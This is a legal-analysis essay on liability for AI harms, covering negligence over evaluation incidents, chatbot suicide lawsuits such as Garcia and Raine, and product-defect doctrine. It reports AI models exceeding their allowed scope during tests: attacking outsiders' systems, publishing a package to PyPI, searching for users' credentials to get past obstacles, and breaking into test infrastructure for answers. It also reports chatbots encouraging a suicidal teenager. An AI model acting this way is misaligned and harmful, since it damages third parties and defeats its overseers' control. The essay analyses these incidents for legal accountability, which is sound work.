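Florida's prosecutors have to prove a guilty mind, but people who sue over accidents can usually rely on negligence, which depends on how much care the defendant took. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered during the PyPI incident could argue that careful testers would have kept the model off the internet, without having to show what the model believed about the registry.

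### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and a foreseeable kind of harm.

Duty is hard to establish here. People whose activities risk injury or property damage normally owe a duty of care even to strangers. But victims of hacking mostly lose time and money, and American and English courts often reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial loss. The company whose user account Opus 4.7 deleted might therefore have to argue that deleting data damages property.

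There is more evidence of breach. In the PyPI case, an outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment, and Axios attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic. The misunderstanding does not excuse either company, since both could have checked the connection. Anthropic concedes that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The runs in its incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

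None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and their false statement that the model had no internet access gave it no rule to follow if it found a connection. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

In the GitHub case, AISI opened the connection on purpose. It explains that the agents needed to download tools and that it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. General security monitoring caught the model, not a system built to watch the evaluation. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

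AISI adds that its settings were common practice. That helps its case, but an American court wouldn't treat it as a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have heard about by radio. Few tugs carried working radios, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AISI says it already uses finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it can hardly argue they were unavailable.

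To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. Anthropic itself believes that isolating the environments would have prevented its incidents. It is less clear that the missing instructions were a cause. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, so a sentence at the top of the prompt might have had little effect by the time the model published its package. Investigators could test this by adding the sentence and running the exercise from the start many times.

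A defendant might also argue that the model's own decision to attack broke the chain of causation. Courts sometimes accept this argument when a third person deliberately does the damage, but not when the risk of that person's act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' rooms unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the thief. Similarly, an attack on someone's systems is the obvious risk of putting a hacking agent on the open internet.

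Any negligence claim over the GitHub attack would probably fail because the attack did no known harm, and carelessness alone gives no one a right to damages. By refusing the model's code, the maintainer may have protected AISI from a lawsuit as well as protecting the project's users.

### Notice from earlier behavior

Under a traditional rule about dog bites, an owner who knows that a dog is dangerous is liable if it bites someone. An earlier bite is good evidence that the owner knew, whatever the dog's state of mind. Similarly, a model's past behavior can show what its maker had reason to expect, even though it leaves the model's state of mind uncertain.

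Anthropic had such a warning months before the GitHub attack. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, described an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as its best aligned yet, but warned that the model could "sometimes employ concerning actions to work around obstacles" and that its skill made it better at evading restrictions. In one case, Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Mythos 5 was a different model, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic knew how Mythos 5 would behave, but it makes it hard to call a reckless search for a way around an obstacle unforeseeable.

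AISI had its own warning. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) notes that AISI had just reported that a model had tried to break into its testing infrastructure for the answers to an impossible task. That report appeared within days of the GitHub attack, and AISI must have known about the attempt before it published the report. By July 24, the press was also reporting that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

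Negligence also covers what people should have known. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine from an environment built by the same partner, but Anthropic didn't find the transcript until August. Under *Sullivan*, a newspaper's unread files didn't prove that it knew of an error. But a negligence claimant needs to show only that a reasonable company would have read the transcript. If Anthropic had read it in January, it could have closed the connection before Mythos 5 used it.

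VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candor. They add that defendants will cite the same warnings as proof that they took the dangers seriously. Unlike a report that a model searches for credentials, general statements about the dangers of AI don't identify anything a tester could fix, so they shouldn't count for much either way. Courts can reduce the incentive to stay silent by asking what reasonable testing would have revealed, although this will be harder for a claimant to prove without a published report.

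Some lawyers would go further and treat notice as knowledge. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the attorney Elimu Kajunju, who argues that after several such hacks companies can't say they didn't know it could happen. That is a good argument for negligence and perhaps recklessness, but it is weaker under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to that law for a charge as it stands.

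### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first trained on alignment environments, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic removed these environments for the second version and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. It chose the second version because its employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now says it is reasonably confident that removing the environments was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information", and that this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

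Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with the information available at the time, so the word "mistake", which a claimant would quote, does not establish it. Anthropic's tests had shown the second version to be slightly worse, but within the normal variation between training runs. The company also had weak evidence that the special environments made the model lazy, and little evidence that they helped. On those facts, the choice looks defensible for an ordinary chatbot. It is harder to defend for a model that testers would run without its usual filters against hacking, particularly after the April report. A reasonable developer might have released the second version and still insisted on sealed test environments.

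Causation is uncertain too. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a wider set of alignment environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. That supports Anthropic's view that the environments help, but an average score can't show that the experimental model would have left PyPI alone. If Anthropic still has that model, it could run it from action 67 and count how often it goes ahead.

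Anthropic has since added live monitors, checks on isolation and rules for outside testers. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use such later precautions to prove negligence, but can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Many courts don't extend the rule to reports that analyze an accident, so a jury might still hear the explanation of the training choice.

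### Weighing a precaution against a risk

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand heard another case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand suggested that its owner was careless if the burden of a precaution was less than the expected loss without it:

burden < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose a tester plans 1,000 runs of a hacking exercise. Sealing the network and monitoring it live would cost $100,000 and prevent every attack on an outsider. Each such attack would cause a $500,000 loss. These sums are invented, as are the frequencies of risky conditions in the second and third rows below.

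| Assumed rate of attacks | Where the rate comes from | Expected loss over 1,000 runs | Careless to skip the precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 23,500 runs | Six attacks in about 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search | $21,000 | No |
| 1 in 12,200 | Mythos 5's 82% rate in simulations, if similar conditions arise in 1 run in 10,000 | $41,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,220 | The same 82%, if they arise in 1 run in 1,000 | $410,000 | Yes |
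| 21% | Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI | $105 million | Yes |

None of these rates is reliable. Anthropic's search covered several models and included every run that it believed could have reached the internet, even if the run hadn't done so. AISI's runs influenced one another, and not every unsanctioned action was an attack worth $500,000. Anthropic warns that its simulated rate is probably too high because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice. The second and third rows differ only in that unknown frequency but lead to opposite conclusions.

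The precaution in this example is worth taking if the model attacks in more than one run in 5,000. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 independent runs without an attack, so a company usually has to decide before it knows the rate.

That uncertainty matters less for precautions that take little effort. Writing a sentence about scope might take ten minutes, and the lowest rate in the table could justify it even if it prevented only a few attacks. The calculation is closer for AISI's open connection, because the burden of closing it includes any loss of realism in the test. But AISI could have allowed only the sites that supplied its tools, which would have kept some of the benefit at much less risk.

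### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When a chatbot causes harm just by giving a wrong answer, its words can supply nearly all the proof. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot, bought full-price tickets and couldn't get the discount.

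To prove negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly told him something untrue, and that he reasonably relied on this and lost money. The screenshot proved what the chatbot had told him, and the airline's own page proved it was false. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

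The tribunal did not need to find out whether the chatbot knew the policy. But it learned little about what care Air Canada had taken, and largely inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. That inference was reasonable because the airline had written the rule, which was simple, and could quickly have tested the chatbot on it. If courts drew the same inference from every false statement by a chatbot, negligence would become liability without fault. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court.

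### A "reasonable computer"

Courts could judge the machine's conduct instead of its manufacturer's. Ryan Abbott proposes this in "The Reasonable Computer" (2018) for machines that do a person's job more safely than people do. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would have acted as the machine did. If not, the manufacturer would be liable, however carefully it had designed the machine. Abbott thinks strict liability for these manufacturers discourages the use of safer machines, because the people the machines replace are liable only for negligence. Once computers are much safer than people, Abbott would judge people by the standard of a reasonable computer.

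Behavioral evidence would be enough to apply this test, and Mythos 5 would probably fail it, since most other models did better with the PyPI transcript. But the comparison depends heavily on the situation. Opus 5 always declined to continue that attack, but it almost never declined when Anthropic put it in the research model's position just before that model moved on to its target's neighbors. The older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time in that position. A court would have to choose which model to treat as the reasonable computer.

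Comparing a model with other models also creates a poor incentive, because it could pass by being no worse than its rivals. Comparing it with people avoids this but can excuse too much. If a careful person might also have been fooled by a realistic simulation, the maker could escape liability even though a locked connection would have prevented the harm. A better approach would use the model's conduct as evidence of what its makers should have expected, but still judge the makers on their precautions.

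### When reasonable care isn't enough

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate theory if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the modern test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

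Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that the existing doctrine of strict liability should decide who pays. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds that this would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. Victims also wouldn't need company records to prove a breach. Strict liability also affects how much of an activity a company undertakes. A negligence court considers whether each test was careful, but a company that pays for every accident also has to consider whether it needs another thousand tests.

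The PyPI incident doesn't support strict liability well. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago, and a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Anthropic says much the same about its incidents, so negligence law already gives testers a reason to seal their networks. Strict liability is also harder to justify because most of the known losses weren't physical and AI agents are now in common use.

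The argument for strict liability is stronger when an agent needs the internet to do its job and developers can't reliably predict its behavior. Anthropic calls robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved problem, which suggests that even a careful company will sometimes release a dangerous model. But strict liability would also make AISI pay for accidents in tests meant to find such models. A legislature could exempt public testers or give them insurance, so that victims recover their losses and testers aren't discouraged from running the tests.

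### California's AB 316 and how people divide the blame

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", though the law doesn't impose strict liability. Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate entity would be hard to make in California.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault. If California law applied to the PyPI case, Anthropic couldn't defend itself by saying that Mythos 5 decided on its own to publish the package. It could still make the similar argument that nobody had reason to expect that decision, and the best evidence against that argument would be the model's earlier behavior.

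The defense might otherwise appeal to jurors. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to score, from 0 to 100, the parties in a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI an average blame score of about 74 and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's score fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. Letting the AI choose its goal as well as the means made no significant difference to how much participants thought it had caused the harm.

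When the researchers swapped the roles, participants saw the human as the greater cause even for the same action, so they weren't simply blaming whoever acted last. When the story included a developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but the AI's rating didn't fall.

That suggests jurors could blame Mythos 5 and still hold Anthropic responsible. But participants scored each party separately, and the scores could add up to more than 100. Jurors who have to divide fault into percentages must make them total 100, and the model isn't a party that can pay damages. A judge may need to tell them that blaming the model doesn't reduce Anthropic's share.

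### The Senate's proposals in autumn 2026

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on September 30 that hacking laws may be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for humans (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He thought ordinary negligence and consumer-protection law could already apply to AI companies. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm also recommended strict liability where an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death.

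Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny that they knew or should have known, and most cases would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. This standard is close to ordinary negligence, though executives could also face prison.

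The rule for operators is less clear. In that account, they would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage, so courts might again have to consider the agent's state of mind. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as covering users who deploy agents recklessly, which places the fault with a person and is much easier to apply.

Another group of senators discussed a duty of care for developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This power could stop a careless test before anyone got hurt, but it wouldn't necessarily let a victim sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws, which could include AB 316 depending on the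 draft's wording.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Several Republicans at the September hearing worried more about falling behind China. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

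## Chatbot death suits and product defect

Families who blame a chatbot for a death usually accuse its maker of carelessness and of selling a defective product. A maker can owe damages for a dangerous design even if it was careful, so a family suing over a defect doesn't have to prove what the chatbot, or anyone at the company, intended. The family must prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused the death, and its main evidence is usually a chat log.

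### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. He died by suicide ten months later, in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built a similar model.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in her 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Within a couple of months, Sewell was dependent on the app, and especially on a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In his last messages, he promised the character that he would come home to her. He then asked what she would say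 if he could do it right now, and the character answered, "please do my sweet king".

Anyone who reads this after his death can see what "home" may have meant to him. The model may have been continuing a love story about a traveler, or it may have connected the word with earlier conversations in which characters had talked about suicide. No one can tell from the log which it was doing, and Garcia didn't have to show that for her product claims.

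The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling in May 2025 established no facts. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the claims for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's complaints concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems, and characters designed to imitate human mannerisms.

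Of the surviving claims, only Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. She pointed to internal research in which Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a language model's text. Conway accepted that this could support an inference that Google knew. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that Google or Character Technologies may have dealt with those concerns afterward, which a judge can't consider at such an early stage. Both Conway and Goldman looked for knowledge in a company's staff and papers rather than in the chatbot.

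Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and the privacy of users' data. The sale also matters to future plaintiffs, because the old models and chat logs are evidence, and a buyer might not keep them unless a court ordered it to.

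### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but never ended them. According to the complaint, those systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

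In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT hadn't caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported.

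OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked repeatedly, while the Raines can argue that a system able to detect the danger 100 times should have done something more effective than repeat its advice. If OpenAI's count and the complaint's count covered the same kind of message, ChatGPT referred Adam to help after roughly a quarter of the messages that OpenAI's systems had flagged.

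The Raines' case is still pending in San Francisco, with no reported verdict or settlement. In February 2026, a judge there began coordinating a group of similar suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

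### Tests for a defect

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under one, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Florida's Supreme Court favored this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). A parent could argue that nobody expects a homework helper to discuss a child's suicide plans with him. California allows the test only where jurors' everyday experience tells them how safely a product should perform. Most jurors have probably used a chatbot, but few will know how one behaves after months of conversation with a suicidal teenager, so lawyers can dispute whether the test applies.

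The other test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive. But in California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That could help the Raines, because OpenAI has most of the information about those risks and benefits.

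The Raines' alternative design is a chatbot that ends dangerous conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. This suggests that the change was technically possible in 2025. It doesn't prove that the change would have been safer, because ending a conversation abruptly might make a suicidal person feel rejected, a risk that doesn't arise when a chatbot refuses to print song lyrics. The family would have a stronger case for a design that transferred the teenager to a trained person.

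In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff has to show that the maker knew of the risk or could have discovered it, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented the harm. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Until August 2024, app stores rated it suitable for children 12 and over.

None of these tests depends on what was going on in the model. Suppose one chatbot mistakes every mention of suicide for fiction, while another recognizes the danger and continues anyway. If they give the same harmful answers equally often, and the same affordable change would prevent those answers, a court should find both defective or neither. The difference between them would matter a good deal in deciding whether the second chatbot deserved blame, and it might help engineers choose a fix.

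Mental states become relevant again if the family seeks punitive damages. California allows these only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and when the defendant is a company, that evidence must implicate its officers, directors or managers.

### What a chat log proves

A plaintiff with a complete log can prove the first step of the case almost immediately, but needs other evidence for the later steps.

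| What the family has to show | What the log contributes | What else could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot wrote the words | Nearly everything, if it is genuine and complete | The company's own copy, with hidden instructions and stored memories |
| It writes such words often enough to be dangerous | One conversation | Repeated runs, and the company's data on other users |
| A safer design would have answered differently | Nothing directly | The same conversation run on other versions |
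| The words caused the death | What the person read, when, and how he replied | Medical records, messages to friends, testimony |

A harmful answer that appears once in ten million conversations might be an accident that no reasonable design would have prevented, but the same answer in one conversation out of 20 is hard to defend. A single log can't establish how often the answer appears.

Investigators could estimate the frequency by taking the model that Adam used, stopping the conversation just before a harmful reply, and having the model answer 500 times. Suppose that 30 of the answers (6%) are harmful, and that a version with an extra safeguard gives five harmful answers (1%) in the same test. The difference is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to seven, which is good evidence that the safeguard makes a harmful reply at that point less likely.

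It's weaker evidence that the safeguard would have protected Adam over several months. If the subject came up 200 times and each answer were independent, a 1% rate of harmful answers would produce at least one 87% of the time, and a 0.1% rate would produce one 18% of the time. The answers wouldn't be independent, though, because a model tends to continue in the tone a conversation has set. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test that sends a model one alarming message at a time would miss that problem.

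Replays also keep the teenager's side of the conversation fixed. If ChatGPT had answered differently in January, he might have written something else in February, and most of the log would not exist. Investigators can have another model play the teenager, but the result then depends on how well it imitates him.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported from its own comparison that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. So a large improvement was possible within months of his death. But OpenAI selected the conversations, and the family would have to show that a similar improvement had been practical before April 2025.

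Whether jurors hear about the newer model depends partly on whether the case is in federal or state court. The federal rule that excludes evidence of later precautions in negligence cases also covers product defects. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent doesn't apply to strict liability, so the Raines may be able to use the newer model as evidence for their strict liability claims.

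### Proving that the words caused a death

Even if reruns prove that a safer chatbot would have given Adam better answers, his parents would still need to show that those answers would probably have made a difference to him. Rerunning the chatbot can't test how he would have responded.

California jurors ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in a death, not whether it was the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat the claim. They even support the argument that he needed more protection, but OpenAI can use them to argue that he would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote. Courts used to treat suicide as a free choice that ended everyone else's responsibility, but they now make exceptions, particularly where the risk of suicide is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

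Statistics about other users might help. In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts often consider how much more common an injury is among people exposed to the product:

share of cases due to exposure = (rate with exposure − rate without it) ÷ rate with exposure

If three in 100,000 users of an unsafe version died by suicide, compared with two in 100,000 users of a safer one, the unsafe version would account for a third of the deaths among its users. A jury with no other evidence couldn't conclude that it had probably caused any particular death. To support that conclusion, the unsafe version would have to more than double the suicide rate, so that it accounted for more than half of the deaths.

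These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot were more at risk to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the chatbot's effect. Companies can avoid that bias by testing a change on a random group of users, but suicide is rare, and a company seldom finds out that a user has died.

The log can be more useful as evidence of the chatbot's effect on the user than of the model's state of mind. If a teenager writes that he is going to talk to his mother tonight, the chatbot advises against it, and he replies that he won't talk to her, the log is direct evidence that the advice changed his plans. Jurors can take his words as a sign of what he was thinking, which they can't safely do with the chatbot's words.

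Even when a chatbot clearly influenced someone, a plaintiff has to tie that influence to a particular harm. OpenAI faces two suits over its chatbot's conversations with Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state case centers on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case on whether it contributed to the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). The chats might have strengthened his suspicion of his mother without making him want to die, so evidence that is sufficient in the state case could be insufficient in the federal one. In April, a federal judge declined to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead.

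### Why company records matter more than activations

Interpretability evidence that ChatGPT's activations had represented Adam as being in danger would help his parents argue that OpenAI could have built a system to act on that information. But OpenAI's moderation software had allegedly scored his messages for the same danger, and a jury can understand those scores without first deciding whether to trust a new scientific method.

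Company records can also provide evidence that no examination of the model could. They may show what testers found before the release, which safeguards managers rejected and why, and whether the company had run an experiment in which users of a safer version spent less time on the app. The Raines allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, and a lawyer would look for proof in the company's emails and test results.

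In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it then reported, that comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The figure shows that suicidal users were foreseeable, and investigators could study these users' conversations to measure how often ChatGPT's answers went wrong. It doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, since many were presumably in trouble before they opened the app.

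### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The companies' broadest defense is that these lawsuits punish speech. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, Character Technologies told Conway that courts had consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss claims against media companies over suicides and killings, including those of minors. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

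Garcia replied that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do", as the National Constitution Center quotes her, and that without an intention to communicate there is no speech to protect. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a supporting brief that chatbot output comes from statistical methods and lacks human intent. Character Technologies answered that it was offering pure speech, which requires no proof of an intended message.

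Garcia's argument would be a problem for anyone who wanted to blame the chatbot itself. Product law allowed her to argue that the chatbot was a dangerous product that meant nothing by its words, and her case was stronger if it had no intentions. A prosecutor who claimed that a chatbot meant to help a killer would need the chatbot to have intentions.

Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights but wasn't prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which posts to remove. The free-speech group FIRE (2025) filed a brief in Conway's court supporting an early appeal, arguing that her short analysis had overlooked how expressive language models are. Goldman finds it absurd to deny that strings of words are speech,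 and thinks the uncertainty is about who is speaking.

I think Goldman is right that a chatbot's output is speech. Readers can learn from, enjoy or be persuaded by a text whether or not its author had a mind, and a rule that denied all protection to machine-written text would let a government ban chatbots from criticizing it. But that wouldn't decide these cases. The law already holds people liable for some harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation, and a requirement to check a user's age or to end a session regulates much more than what a chatbot says.

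Goldman argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment categorically forbids the government from requiring them online. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision doesn't cover every chatbot, but the First Amendment no longer forbids all online age-check requirements.

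### Is a chatbot a product?

The companies also argue that a chatbot is a service. Product liability developed around physical goods such as cars and water heaters, and Goldman would limit it to them. The usual American definition of a product covers tangible property, as well as other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in much the same way. Sanchez (2026) reads that definition as including intangible products but excluding services.

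Courts have mostly dealt with this by separating a product's design from the content it delivers. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff, who was hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe similar reasoning in *Garcia* and related cases. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) likewise emphasizes that Conway focused on how the chatbot was designed to interact with users rather than on individual messages.

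Goldman says the distinction can't be maintained because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is weak when the defect is a lack of age checks, which doesn't depend on what the characters wrote. It is stronger in *Raine*, where much of the alleged harm came from the answers themselves and a safer design would largely mean different answers.

Two older cases from the same federal appeals court suggest how to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the court treated a misleading chart for pilots as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), it refused to do the same for an encyclopedia of mushrooms, though readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. The judges in *Winter* compared the chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use without considering its ideas, and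 suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product.

A chatbot can provide expression, as a novel does, or serve as a tool, as a compass does. Someone who asks one for a story about a dragon wants expression. A safeguard that should detect a suicidal child and respond is much closer to a compass. A court could treat the safeguard as a product and measure its failure rate by running it, without holding anyone strictly liable for the idea in any particular sentence.

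### The attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June over the shooting and other harms. The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

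These suits rely on consumer-protection laws, so the central accusation is that OpenAI misled people about safety. A state seeking penalties under such a law generally doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, which removes the hardest step in *Raine*. The state has to compare what the company told the public with what it knew. Repeated runs can show how ChatGPT behaves, and internal test results can show whether OpenAI knew this when it made its promises.

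OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so most of the states' evidence may concern older versions. The change could affect which safeguards a court orders now, but it wouldn't excuse an earlier false statement. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that the teenagers' version did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The states can use such tests to argue that the danger continues. All eight cases are at an early stage.

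### The European Union's new rules

American plaintiffs have to argue that software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a remote server. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive.

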